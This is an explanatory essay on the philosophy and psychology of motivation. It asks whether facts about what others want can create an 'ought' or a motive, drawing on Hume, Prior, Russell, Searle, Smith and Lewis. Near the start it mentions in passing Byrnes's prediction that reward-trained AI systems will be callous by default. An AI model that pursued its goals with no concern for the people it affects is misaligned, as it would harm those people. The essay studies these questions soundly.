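# Is, ought and motivation: whether learning what others want can move an agent with no innate social drive

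## The question and the terms it uses

People learn a great deal about what others believe, want and feel just by watching them. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether this knowledge can by itself motivate the watcher to act or only steers motives the watcher already has. If the watcher must already have motives, a further question is whether these must include an inborn responsiveness to other people, or whether motives such as hunger and the desire for comfort would be enough to start from.

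In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on the neuroscience of motivation, illustrates the problem with an ice cream queue. He asks the reader to imagine someone with no innate social drives watching a man named Ahmed stand in the queue. The watcher learns something about Ahmed's goals and beliefs, and sees that after a few minutes he gets ice cream and nobody minds. Byrnes describes this knowledge as 100% "is" and 0% "ought". The watcher now knows that queuing is possible and what it leads to, but this creates no wish to queue unless the watcher already likes ice cream. Byrnes uses the example in an argument predicting that future AI systems trained by reward will be callous by default, but it applies to any agent that can watch and learn.

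### What the watcher knows and what the watcher wants

An *is-claim* is a statement of how things are, including what is in someone's mind. "Ahmed wants ice cream" and "the queue is six people long" are both is-claims. An *ought-claim* is a statement of what someone should do or of what would be good, such as "Ahmed should let the child go first". A *motive* is a state that inclines an agent to act, whether or not the agent thinks the act is right. A watcher who drifts towards the queue has a motive to join it, but may have no opinion about whether anybody should.

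Byrnes uses "ought" for both. The "preexisting ought" in the example is that ice cream is yummy, which is a liking rather than a judgement about what anyone should do. This loose usage reflects Byrnes's view, set out in *Valence & Normativity*, an essay on how the brain marks thoughts as good or bad, that the line between "X is the moral thing to do" and "I want to do X" is a fuzzy boundary between learned categories. The boundary may be fuzzy, but people smoke while thinking that they shouldn't, and much of the philosophical dispute is about how judgement and motive connect, so it helps to have a word for each. The watcher's liking for ice cream is an *existing evaluation*, meaning a liking, aversion or goal that the agent has before learning the fact in question.

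The fact and the evaluation do different jobs. What the watcher learns is a conditional (if you stand in the queue, you get ice cream), and someone who can't stand ice cream can learn it equally well and walk on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) has a medical version. The belief that an antibiotic will cure an infection may lead a person to take it, if she also believes that she has the infection and either desires to be cured or judges that she ought to treat it. Without one of those, the belief leaves her where she was. (The "either ... or" is careful. It leaves room for a judgement to do the work of a desire, which some philosophers think possible.)

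Ought-claims can also fail to motivate the listener. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes imagines telling someone that trousers must have an even number of belt loops because an odd number would be bad. The listener understands the claim but has no idea why it should matter.

A watcher who does like ice cream now has two desires. Wanting the ice cream is a *final desire*, wanting something for its own sake. Wanting a place in the queue is an *instrumental desire*, wanting something because it leads to something else one wants. A single desire can be both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), which calls final desires "intrinsic", gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well partly for the child's sake and partly because he would lose sleep otherwise. *Concern*, a final desire that another person fare well, is hard to study because a father who cared only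 about his sleep might behave just like a loving one for years.

To understand why Ahmed is standing there, the watcher needs *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Byrnes denies that facts about what someone wants are in themselves more motivating than facts about queues, and points out that hunters and soldiers apply theory of mind to the animals and people they are about to kill.

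Now suppose the shutter comes down just as Ahmed reaches the window. A watcher who knows that Ahmed is disappointed has *cognitive empathy*, which is knowing what another person feels. If the watcher also feels sad, that is *affective empathy*, a feeling of one's own in response to another's feeling. Neither amounts to concern. A watcher who feels sad might find Ahmed an ice cream elsewhere, or might look away until the feeling passes. Byrnes argues in *Social drives 1* (2025) that because seeing a friend suffer is unpleasant, it pushes people towards both helping and looking away.

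Psychologists and computer scientists who study learning have their own terms for this scene. A learner's *world model* is the part that predicts what will happen, and seeing Ahmed served improves the watcher's. A *value estimate* is a learned guess of how much reward a situation or plan will bring. *Reward* is the internal signal that trains a learner to repeat or avoid what led to it, so the ice cream is not the reward. *Social drives 1* gives the example of cheese, which is not a reward, although eating it will probably set off reward signals in a hungry mouse's brain. Whether an event is rewarding therefore depends on how the agent works inside, and Ahmed's smile might set off a reward signal in one person watching the queue but not in another.

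An *innate social drive* is an inborn mechanism that produces reward or aversion from other people's states or attitudes, not only from one's own body. Byrnes's candidates include "Sympathy Reward", which makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy, and "Approval Reward", which makes it pleasant to think that a friend admires you. Byrnes pictures a drive as a small circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem that sends out signals in certain situations. A goal such as reducing suffering is not inborn in this way, because it uses concepts that a person has to learn.

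An innate social drive can make someone unkind as well as kind. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes attributes compassion and friendship to such drives, but also spite. In the ice cream example, an ordinary person who sees Ahmed in the queue may think "poor guy", or may think that only losers eat ice cream at this hour. Both reactions add an evaluation to the facts.

Byrnes says that the view of an agent without social drives "overlaps somewhat" with that of a callous sociopath. The clinical research term for sociopathy is *psychopathy*, a personality pattern marked by callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and antisocial behaviour, which clinicians usually score on a checklist. Psychologists describe children and adolescents with low guilt, low concern and shallow emotion as having *callous-unemotional traits*. Neither term is defined by innate drives. A callous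 person might lack some social drive, have a weak one, or have an ordinary one that fear or upbringing has suppressed, and distinguishing these cases requires evidence.

### Three claims behind one slogan

"Is" does not imply "ought", Byrnes writes of the queue. People use that slogan for at least three different claims, and often slide from one to another within a paragraph:

1. The logical claim: no ought-claim follows logically from is-claims about others.
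2. The motivational claim: no belief about others motivates without some desire.
3. The developmental claim: no lasting concern for others develops in an agent without an innate social drive.

Someone can accept the logical claim and reject the motivational one. Suppose Ahmed faints in the heat, and a bystander comes to believe that he needs help and steps forward. Even if "I ought to help" does not follow logically from "Ahmed needs help", the belief may still have caused the step. One thought often causes another that doesn't follow from it, as when a song reminds someone of a particular summer, and a belief might cause a motive in the same way.

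Some philosophers think this happens, at least with moral beliefs. They reject the *Humean theory of motivation*, the view that every motive needs a desire as well as a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them hold that believing it is right to keep a promise moves a person directly, while others hold that the belief first produces a desire, which then moves the person. Neither position requires a valid argument from facts to oughts.

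The logical claim could also be false while the motivational claim was true. Suppose a sound proof showed, from facts about Ahmed alone, that the watcher ought to help. The watcher might follow every step, agree with the conclusion and feel no motivation to help. Philosophers call someone who makes moral judgements but is unmoved by them an amoralist, and they disagree about whether one could exist. *Motivational internalism* is the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motive to do it. On this view, an apparent amoralist must be insincere, confused about moral words, or affected by something like depression or weakness of will.

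The developmental claim does not follow from the motivational one either. An infant might at first want only a full stomach and a dry bottom, and its mother's arrival might regularly come before both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, the philosopher Timothy Schroeder thinks reward-based learning will tend to give this infant a final desire for its mother's presence, even if it never notices that she is useful. This is compatible with the motivational claim because the infant has had desires throughout, but it started with desires only about its own body and acquired one about another person.

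An infant can want its mother present without wanting her to do well. But a contented mother may predict food better than a miserable one, and if so, the same kind of learning might bring the infant closer to wanting that too. The motivational claim allows this, because it requires some desire but does not restrict where that desire came from.

The developmental claim includes the word "lasting" because a learned desire may fade. According to *Social drives 1*, such a desire persists only if it tracks a real and persistent pattern in the learner's rewards, and otherwise the learner promptly unlearns it. A child who can open the fridge no longer needs a parent to eat, so a fondness for the parent that came only from food should fade. If it doesn't, either some other reward sustains it or the account of unlearning is wrong.

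### What would count against each claim

One valid argument with only is-claims about others as premises and an ought-claim as its conclusion would refute the logical claim. The premises would need checking for hidden evaluations. For example, "The vendor cheated Ahmed" looks like a plain report, but part of its meaning may be that the vendor did something wrong. Experiments can't help here, because the question David Hume raised in the eighteenth century is about which conclusions follow from which premises.

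The motivational claim depends heavily on what "some desire" means. The PhilPapers summary of the topic notes that philosophers often use "desire" for any state that motivates. In that sense, it is almost trivial that action needs a desire. Opponents of the Humean theory can agree, and add that the belief came first. In the summary's example, the belief that one is morally obliged to donate $200 to Oxfam directly produces a desire to donate, without depending on any earlier desire to do whatever morality requires.

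The claim is stronger if the desire must exist before the belief is formed, as the liking for ice cream does. Neil Sinhababu, a defender of the Humean theory, includes this requirement by splitting the theory into two parts. The first is that action requires only a desire and a belief about means and ends. The second is that reasoning can change a person's desires only if a desire is among its premises. A new desire reached by reasoning from beliefs alone would be a counterexample to the second part.

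Finding desires at work whenever people act would not settle the dispute. As the philosopher Joshua May pointed out in *Moral judgment and motivation* (2012), many opponents of the Humean theory already accept that desires are always present, and the crucial question for experiments is whether they must always precede normative beliefs. This is hard to test, since a Humean can nearly always propose an earlier desire that nobody noticed. Even a counterexample involving a moral belief would not settle the case of the queue, because judging "I ought to help Ahmed" could move people on its own while merely knowing what Ahmed wants does not.

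The developmental claim is the most open to experiment. It would be false if an agent whose rewards came only from its own body came to want others to fare well for their own sake, and kept wanting this after it stopped bringing rewards. Most everyday good behaviour is poor evidence either way, because an agent that cares about others and one that only pursues its own interests act alike when cooperating benefits them. Byrnes thinks it is a misconception that an agent with incentives to cooperate in the 95% of situations where cooperating is in its interest will also cooperate in the other 5%. Someone who disagrees needs evidence from the 5%, where the helper gives something up and gets nothing back, and from more than one or two such occasions, since a habit can outlast its rewards for a while.

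Simulated agents suit this test well because the experimenter writes the reward function and can check that it contains nothing social, which nobody can do with a person. Almost everyone presumably has some innate social drive, so a child who grows kinder in a kind home doesn't show that concern can develop without one, however much the home contributed. Callous people are the nearest thing to a natural experiment, but an imperfect one. A person who reads others accurately and doesn't care about them shows that theory of mind is not enough for concern, but what that person lacks could be an inborn drive or something that other people learn in childhood.

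## Whether an "ought" follows from facts about what people want

Philosophers have proposed several counterexamples to the logical claim. They usually aim them at a single paragraph by David Hume.

### Hume's paragraph

Hume's paragraph on "is" and "ought" closes *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of Book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). Hume complains that writers on morality begin with statements about God or human affairs that use "is", then switch without notice to statements that use "ought". He argues that "ought" expresses a new relation, so these writers should explain how it can be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it", which he says "seems altogether inconceivable".

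Shortly before this, Hume asks the reader to examine a wilful murder. He says you will find only "certain passions, motives, volitions and thoughts", and will not find the vice until you look into yourself and find a feeling of disapproval. The list already includes people's mental states, so on Hume's account someone who knew everything the killer and the victim wanted would still not have found the wrongness.

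According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading is that Hume's is-ought paragraph states a law of logic, "Hume's Law", that no set of purely factual premises entails an ethical conclusion. Some readers go further and take Hume to mean that moral judgements don't state facts at all. Others think the paragraph is about how people first come to distinguish virtue from vice, which requires feeling as well as reasoning. On that reading, someone who already has moral concepts may draw moral conclusions from facts about how a character trait affects people.

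Alasdair MacIntyre objected to the logical reading in 1959 because Hume himself seems to infer "ought" from "is" readily. For example, Hume concludes that fasting and celibacy are vices because they are harmful and disagreeable. Qu, in *Laying Down Hume's Law*, replies that Hume relies on a further premise, that harmful and disagreeable qualities are vices, and that this premise is itself moral. Qu also thinks Hume meant to rule out inductive inferences as well as deductive ones. This matters for a watcher, who learns mostly by induction. Seeing three hundred people glare at queue-jumpers is good evidence that people there disapprove of queue-jumping, but that conclusion is still an is-claim.

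Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, reads Hume's paragraph more modestly, as saying that you can't get out of a valid argument what you didn't put in. Pigden suggests that by "deduction" Hume probably meant the syllogism, in which every term in the conclusion must already appear in the premises. Hume is right about syllogisms, but modern logic allows other kinds of inference, and some of them raise problems for his claim.

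### Prior's dilemma

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior defended Hume's Law in a 1949 book and then recanted. Prior (1960), in *The autonomy of ethics*, used the rule that if a statement is true, then "either this statement or that one" is true too, whatever "that one" may be. So from

- Tea is popular in England

it follows that

- Either tea is popular in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

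Hume's Law fails whether or not the either-or sentence is an ought-claim. If it is, an ought-claim has followed from a fact about tea. If it isn't, then neither it nor "Tea is not popular in England" is an ought-claim, yet together they entail that every New Zealander ought to be shot, which is one. One of those premises is false, but the argument is still valid, because validity requires only that the conclusion would be true if the premises were.

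Classing the sentence as "mixed" doesn't help much, because the law was supposed to rule out deriving an ought-claim from any premises outside ethics. Some logicians reject the rule that the second argument uses, that "A or B" and "not A" together imply B. Humberstone shows in *A Farewell to Fragility* that rejecting the rule doesn't avoid the dilemma either, because a variant works without it, provided that the denial of a non-ethical statement is always non-ethical.

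So the logical claim, taken literally, is false. But Prior's arguments seem like a trick, and the philosopher J. M. Shorter pointed out in 1961 that they are useless for deciding what to do.

### A barrier with an exception

Pigden replaces the duty in this argument with being a hedgehog. "Tea is popular in England, so either tea is popular in England or every New Zealander is a hedgehog" is just as valid, but it tells us nothing about hedgehogs. An expression is *vacuous* in a conclusion if you can replace it throughout with any other expression of the same grammatical type and the argument stays valid. Pigden proves that a non-logical term missing from the premises can appear in a valid conclusion only vacuously. Hume's Law, restated as the claim that "ought" can appear only vacuously in a conclusion validly drawn from premises without it, is one instance of this result.

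The proof works only if "ought" is an ordinary word like "hedgehog". Many logicians treat it as a logical word like "not" or "necessarily", with rules of its own. Gerhard Schurz proved a similar result that allows for this. If "ought" appears only in the conclusion of a valid argument, you can replace whatever is in its scope and the argument stays valid. For example, the tea argument is still valid if its conclusion says that New Zealanders ought to be pampered instead.

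Neither result covers every barrier of this kind. Facts about particular things don't seem to entail claims about all things of a kind, and facts about the past don't seem to entail claims about the future, but Prior's trick works against these barriers too. For example, "Ahmed likes ice cream, so either Ahmed likes ice cream or all children do" seems to derive a claim about all children from a fact about one man. Restall and Russell (2010) proposed a common treatment of such barriers in *Barriers to Consequence*. Gillian Russell repaired its defects in *How to Prove Hume's Law* and developed the approach at length in the book *Barriers to Entailment* (2023).

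Russell's definition uses the standard logic of "ought". In this logic, at least one possible world, or way things could be, counts as ideal, and "It ought to be that p" is true when p is true in every ideal world. A sentence is *normative* if there is some case where it is true and could be made false by changing only which worlds count as ideal. "Jones ought to pay" is normative, but "Jones is in debt" is not, because changing which worlds are ideal doesn't affect whether Jones is in debt.

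The theorem then says that a normative conclusion never follows from non-normative premises, unless the premises guarantee the conclusion whichever worlds count as ideal. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the exception does not apply. Then in some case the premises are true, and some change of ideals makes the conclusion false.
2. Make that change. The premises stay true, because they are non-normative.
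3. The premises are now true and the conclusion false, so the argument was invalid.

Prior's dilemma no longer works. The either-or sentence is normative, because if tea were unpopular its truth would depend on the ideals. When it is inferred from the fact that tea is popular in England, the exception applies, because no change of ideals can make it false while tea is popular. When it serves as a premise alongside "Tea is not popular in England", the premises together are normative, so the inference doesn't cross the barrier. Restall and Russell's earlier version left the either-or sentence unclassified, because it counted a sentence as normative only if a change of ideals could make it false in *every* case where it was true.

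The exception also covers a more serious example. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can". If so, "Jones cannot save the child" entails "It is not the case that Jones ought to save the child". Russell accepts this inference as valid, because no choice of ideal worlds can include an impossible world. Pigden doubts that it is a matter of logic. Martin Luther thought that God's foreknowledge made every human act necessary but that some acts were still forbidden, and it seems harsh to say that he contradicted himself.

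In one sense the exception undermines the law, since any valid argument from non-normative premises to a normative conclusion will fall under it. But the theorem provides a test, which is whether a different set of ideals would make the conclusion false while all the facts, including everything that everybody wants, stay fixed. The inference "Ahmed wants help, so the watcher ought to help him" is invalid by this test. As long as the watcher could walk past, we can count a world where he does so as ideal, which makes the conclusion false while Ahmed wants help as much as before. Adding more facts about Ahmed's wishes won't make the inference valid.

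The result is about logic, and people often read too much into it. In a review of *Barriers to Entailment*, Pigden (2025) notes that there is a matching barrier between past and future, yet nobody concludes from it that claims about the future aren't factual. Nor does the theorem refute someone who thinks that rightness just consists in people getting what they want. Such a person may say that the ideals couldn't really change while the wants stayed fixed. Pigden answers that the statement connecting wants to rightness, even if it is necessarily true, is not a truth of logic, so it has to be added as a premise.

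### What Jones owes Smith

John Searle thought that some premises about people already contain enough. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, starts from a man making a noise:

1. Jones said to Smith the words "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. Jones promised Smith the money.
3. By promising, Jones took on an obligation to pay.
4. Jones has an obligation to pay.
5. Jones ought to pay.

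To get from 1 to 2, Searle adds a fact about English usage and some facts about the occasion (Jones is conscious, speaks English and isn't acting in a play). The step to 3 is supposed to hold by definition, since promising is undertaking an obligation. The last two steps need the proviso "other things being equal". If that proviso looks like a hidden evaluation, Searle is willing to move it into the conclusion, which would still be an ought: other things being equal, Jones ought to pay.

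Critics disagree about where the derivation goes wrong. In *How not to derive 'ought' from 'is'*, Thomson and Thomson (1969) dispute the steps from 3 to 5. Sikora (1975) accepts that a promise creates at least a prima facie obligation, but denies that purely factual grounds can settle whether someone has promised. Sikora seems to have identified the weaker step. If "promised" means only that Jones did what English speakers call promising, we can grant that he promised and still ask whether he ought to pay. If it means that Jones took on a duty, then the rule that saying those words amounts to promising is no longer just a fact about usage.

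Searle anticipates a similar objection, that an anthropologist could go through the same steps and mean only "he did what they call promising" and "according to them he ought to pay". He replies that this is a parallel argument about reported attitudes, which doesn't show that the literal argument is invalid. That is correct, but an observer who rejects the practice of promising can accept only the anthropologist's version without misunderstanding any of the words. Searle treats whether to have the practice as a separate question, asked from outside it.

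Searle insists that the "ought" in step 5 is categorical, meaning that Jones ought to pay whether or not he feels like it. But it is an "ought" only for Jones. A passer-by who overhears the promise learns that Jones ought to pay Smith but acquires no duty. If the derivation works, it works because of something Jones did, and what Smith wants plays no part in it.

### Ferries and burglars

The more common argument starts from a want. For example, a woman wants to catch the last ferry and can do so only by leaving now, so she ought to leave now.

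Saying that someone ought to do something often means only that her goal requires it. In that sense, an "ought" does follow from facts about what she wants, but the conclusion is still an is-claim, despite the word "ought". In the same sense, a burglar who wants to get in unseen ought to try the back window. The householder can agree and still lock that window, because the "ought" is conditional on a goal and gives no instruction to an observer who doesn't share it.

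Even this modest "ought" usually depends on more than one want. *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (2013) criticises logicians for trying to capture "ought" with a single operator, when practical advice depends on belief, action, causation and desire together. If the woman would miss her sister's speech by leaving now, the fact that she wants to catch the ferry doesn't settle what she should do.

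Someone might instead mean that she ought to leave, full stop. That needs a further premise, such as that people ought to do whatever their goals require, but the burglar is a counterexample. A weaker premise is that people ought either to take the necessary means or to give up the goal, but she could satisfy that by giving up on the ferry. Scholars disagree about whether Hume thought reason requires even that much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he never says whether failing to take the known means to one's end is contrary to reason.

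Now suppose the watcher reasons, "She wants to catch the ferry and can do so only if I drive her, so I ought to drive her." This argument has a larger gap, because the want is hers and the "ought" applies to him. Pigden, following Prior's early book, describes the same gap in a theological argument. "God commands that I do X" yields "I ought to do X" only with the premise that I ought to do what God commands. The watcher needs a premise saying that he ought to help people get what they want, at least when helping takes little effort. The argument works if he accepts this premise, but he can't derive it from how badly she wants to catch the ferry.

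### Following an argument and acting on it

Even if Searle's derivation is sound, Jones could accept it and still keep the five dollars he promised to pay. A driver could also pull over for a woman running for the ferry without deriving an "ought" first. Russell's theorem is about which sentences must be true if others are, so it can't establish what motivates people.

Hume also separated moral knowledge from motivation: "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." Pigden, quoting J. L. Mackie, calls the is-ought paragraph an afterthought, largely independent of Hume's arguments about the passions. The claim about motivation therefore needs its own argument, and Hume's was that reason alone can never move anyone to act.

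## Whether a belief can motivate without a desire

Hume's argument about reason and action is in Book 2 of the *Treatise*, published a year before the paragraph on "is" and "ought". The Humean theory of motivation still starts from it, though modern defenders have replaced parts of his argument.

### Hume's two arguments

Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, divides reasoning into two kinds. The first, which includes arithmetic, concerns relations between ideas. A merchant adds up what he owes only because he wants to know what sum will clear the debt. The second concerns causes and effects. When we expect pleasure from something, we want it, and we come to want whatever leads to it. Reasoning discovers what leads to it, but "the impulse arises not from reason, but is only directed by it". Someone who is indifferent to both a cause and its effect stays indifferent after learning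 that one produces the other, like the watcher who can't stand ice cream.

The argument depends on Hume's statement that reason "is nothing but the discovery of this connexion". A philosopher who thinks reasoning can also discover which goals are worth having will reject that statement, and Hume doesn't defend it in this passage.

Hume's second argument is that passions, unlike beliefs, don't represent anything. A belief is false when it fails to match the facts. But being angry, he says, doesn't refer to anything else, just as being thirsty or more than five feet tall doesn't, so anger can't be false or contradict reason. We call a passion unreasonable only when it comes with a mistaken belief. If I want a fruit for its taste and you convince me that it tastes foul, I stop wanting it, but the error was in my belief about the taste.

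This is hard to accept as it stands. People are usually angry at someone about something, and a desire for fruit is about fruit. Beliefs and desires must therefore differ in some way other than whether they are about something.

Hume also explains why people think that reason moves them. Some desires are so calm that we notice them only by what they make us do, and we mistake them for reason. David Lewis (1999) treats a modern example the same way in *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988. Your philosophy department must choose between hiring Neiss, an affable old friend, and Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good. This looks like a belief overriding a desire, but Lewis replies that you also desire to hire the best candidate, and that this desire is merely "cold" while your desire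 to hire Neiss is "warm".

The reply may be right. But if a desire need not feel like anything, the word "desire" could end up meaning only "whatever moved you", which would make the theory trivial. A Humean needs a fuller account of what desires are.

### Direction of fit

The usual modern account starts from a story by Elizabeth Anscombe, retold in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001). A man goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective writes down what he buys. If butter is on the shopper's list but he has picked up margarine, he should change what is in the basket. If the detective has written butter for the margarine, he should change his list. A belief is like the detective's list because it should match the world, while a desire is like the shopper's because its aim is to make the world match it. Philosophers call this difference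 *direction of fit*.

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, built an argument on it:

1. Having a motivating reason is, among other things, having a goal.
2. Having a goal is being in a state that the world must fit.
3. Being in a state that the world must fit is desiring.

If all this is true, every motivating reason includes a desire.

The first premise is plausible for deliberate action, but it leaves open where the goal came from. In *The possibility of altruism*, Nagel (1970) distinguished desires that just come over us, such as hunger, from desires that we arrive at by thinking. Suppose a driver stops for a stranger because she thinks he needs help. We can say that she wanted to help him, but Nagel held that whatever explains this desire also explains why she stopped, so the desire adds nothing to the explanation. If Nagel is right, Smith's argument shows that a desire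 accompanies every action, which Nagel accepts, but not that the desire came first.

The second premise relies on a metaphor, since it isn't clear in what sense the world "must" fit anything. Smith explains the difference by what each state tends to do. A belief that it is raining tends to disappear when you see that it isn't, while a desire for rain tends to persist and make you reach for the watering can. Both tendencies have exceptions. A mother may keep believing her son is innocent despite the evidence against him, and some football supporters stop wanting their team to win once it is three goals down. Smith can reply that these are only tendencies, but if belief and desire differ in their tendencies, a state that is partly like each no longer looks impossible.

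The third premise holds only if such a state is impossible. Smith thinks it is, because a single state can't both disappear and persist when its content turns out to be false. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare argue that this is a mistake. Someone who believes that racism is wrong wants there to be less racism, not for racism to stop being wrong. The belief has to fit whether racism is wrong, while the desire aims to change how much racism there is, so one state could do both without contradiction. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply to Smith published the same year, also concluded that his arguments don't settle the matter in the Humean's favour.

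According to the MIT notes, the remaining argument against a hybrid state is simplicity. If ordinary beliefs and desires already explain what people do, we have no reason to add one.

### Graders, bees and a film about textile workers

Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, gives a detailed argument from simplicity for the theory, and defends it only for human beings, not for every possible agent. On his account, a desire does more than motivate. It brings pleasure when its object starts to look more likely and displeasure when it looks less likely. It also draws attention to things connected with its object, and vivid images strengthen it. He distinguishes positive desires, which bring delight or disappointment, from aversions, which bring relief or anxiety.

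This helps explain the feeling of obligation, which philosophers have often offered as a motive that isn't a desire. Suppose a teacher has promised to return his students' papers by morning when friends stop by on their way to a party. The party seems exciting, but breaking the promise seems dreadful. If he stays to grade, he may say he is doing what he has to do, not what he wants to do. Sinhababu says that an aversion to breaking the promise moves him, which is why he feels anxiety rather than disappointment at the thought of failing. An anti-Humean can say that the teacher's belief about what is right produces the same feelings. But both sides already need aversions to explain other cases, such as a person who gets up and moves because there are bees around her. Sinhababu concludes that the Humean can explain the teacher's case without introducing anything new.

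This is a good argument against a special feeling of obligation. It is weaker against the view that the teacher's belief *caused* an ordinary aversion, since that view adds a causal route but no new kind of state. Adding the route would be justified if some case could not be explained without it.

Stephen Darwall offered such a case in *Impartial Reason* (1983). Roberta has grown up comfortably and given little thought to other people's hardship. At university she sees a film about the conditions of textile workers in the American South. It shocks her, and she decides to spend a few hours a week promoting a boycott. Learning how other people live seems to have given her a new motive that served no desire she already had.

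On the Humean explanation that Sinhababu's principles supply, Roberta already had an aversion to people suffering, and the film's images strengthened it. She had seen little suffering in her comfortable town. Her shock fits this explanation, because bad news upsets people who wanted things to be otherwise. It also fits Darwall's explanation, in which learning about the workers upset her without any earlier desire playing a part. We could separate the two only by showing the film to someone who understood it as well as Roberta did but, unlike her, had no prior aversion to suffering.

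### Lewis's theorem

Lewis used mathematics to try to refute the anti-Humean view that believing something would be good necessarily brings a desire for it, at least in a rational person. His exact version of this view, the *desire-as-belief thesis*, is that a rational person desires a thing precisely to the degree that she believes it would be good.

Let A be the statement "Ahmed gets ice cream". Let Å, pronounced "A-halo", be the statement that it would be good if he did. A person's *credence* P in a statement is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1, and V(A) is how desirable she finds A, on the same scale. The argument then runs:

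1. Desire-as-belief: V(A) = P(Å).
2. Invariance: learning that A is true doesn't change V(A).
3. Desire-as-belief must hold after she learns A as well as before. So her credence in Å must also stay the same when she learns A. In symbols, P(Å given A) = P(Å), which means that A and Å are independent.
4. Ordinary learning can destroy that independence.

The fourth step is the surprising one. Suppose, for example, that the watcher has a credence of 0.5 in A and 0.5 in Å, and regards them as unrelated. A reliable friend tells her that at least one of them is true. The standard rule for revising credences, *Bayesian conditioning*, is to drop the cases that her new information rules out and scale up the rest in proportion.

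| | Before | After learning "A or Å" |
|---|---|---|
| A and Å both true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A true, Å false | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A false, Å true | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Both false | 1/4 | 0 |
| Credence in Å | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Credence in Å, given A | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Desire-as-belief implies that she now desires A to degree 2/3. If she then learned that A is true, her desire would have to fall to 1/2, which invariance forbids. She can't keep desire-as-belief, invariance and the standard rule together, and Lewis gave up desire-as-belief. Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that requiring only a rough match between desire and belief doesn't rescue the thesis, because in some cases the two differ greatly.

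### What the theorem leaves standing

Most critics accept the algebra and ask whether an anti-Humean needs the premises.

Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, reject the second one, invariance. Lewis was working within Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, where desirability usually measures how welcome a piece of news would be. If you are almost sure that you will survive the day, hearing that you will is barely news, though hearing that you won't would be devastating. So the desirability of something good moves towards neutral as you become sure of it, and invariance is false.

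That would save desire-as-belief from Lewis, but Stefánsson and Bradley object that the simple thesis equates how *good* you think something is with how *sure* you are that it is good. If your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard and you are nearly certain that it would be good if Ann were safe, desire-as-belief puts the desirability of her rescue close to 1. Saving both friends seems about twice as desirable as saving one, so its desirability should be close to 2, but a credence cannot be higher than 1.

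Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed a thesis without this fault. A rational person desires a thing to the degree of the goodness she expects from it:

V(A) = the sum, over each degree of goodness i, of i × P(the world is good to degree i, given A).

If A would bring 10 units of good with probability 0.8 and none otherwise, an agent should desire A to degree 8. Broome says Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this. Humeans think people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is, and anti-Humeans deny it. Decision theory takes the goodness levels as given, so it can't be used to settle their disagreement.

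Lewis did not try to refute one anti-Humean view, which Huw Price had suggested. As Campbell (2017) explains in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, Price matched the desire for A with the credence in Å *given A*. Lewis's argument does not refute this view, because learning A makes no difference to a credence that already takes A as given. Lewis answered that Price's view amounts to saying that all rational people desire a single objective good, and he called this kind of anti-Humeanism "comparatively simple and unproblematic". His target was a view on which beliefs fix desires, but equally well-informed rational people can still value different things. Campbell argues that Lewis's argument does not refute this view either, because each person might have her own standard of good against which she measures everything.

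Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, proved a stronger version of Lewis's result and then suggested three ways an anti-Humean could avoid it. She could use causal decision theory, which rates an act by what it would cause rather than what it would be evidence for. This helps against Lewis's result, but the Ann and Bob case is still a problem. She could also say that decision theory can't express her view, or that the result applies only to hyper-idealised agents. The last response seems the most important for a question about human motives, since nobody has exact credences in every combination of statements, and a belief may well cause a desire without matching it exactly.

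Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, note that what the watcher learns in examples like the one above, "A or Å", is a peculiar mixture of fact and value. They separate the two by treating a possible world as a complete set of non-evaluative facts paired with a complete set of facts about what is good. If a person's credences about the two are independent, learning a purely non-evaluative fact doesn't change her beliefs about value, and desire-as-belief is consistent with invariance. If she does see a correlation between what is true and what is good, learning about one should change her view of the other, and invariance is less appealing. A Humean rejects desire-as-belief, while an anti-Humean can reject either the correlations or invariance.

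What Ahmed wants in the ice cream queue is a non-evaluative fact. Given the separation, a watcher whose credences fit the construction can learn everything about his wants without changing her beliefs about which outcomes are good. She might still change her mind about a particular act when she learns what it leads to. So the construction preserves the link from evaluative belief to desire by preventing facts about other people from changing what she believes is good.

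Hájek and Pettit's solution is to let the meaning of Å shift with the state of mind of whoever considers it. If "that would be good" means "I approve of that", then Å becomes a different statement when her attitudes change, and the proof can't begin. Lewis foresaw this and wrote that "no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory". The victory means little for the watcher, because she doesn't get beliefs about her own approval from Ahmed. Hájek and Pettit have a more substantial version for "right", which can mean whatever has the best expected results by the agent's own estimate of the probabilities. That estimate varies from person to person, even though what counts as good can stay the same.

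The theorem rules out a fixed set of value statements in which an agent's credence always equals the agent's desire and never changes on learning that the thing desired is true. An anti-Humean can still hold that rational desire follows expected goodness, that it follows a single objective good, or that evaluative beliefs cause desires, but not in exact proportion. The Humean theory doesn't depend on the result either. Stefánsson and Bradley note that a Humean can accept desire-as-belief as a requirement of rationality, because requiring two states to go together doesn't make them the same state.

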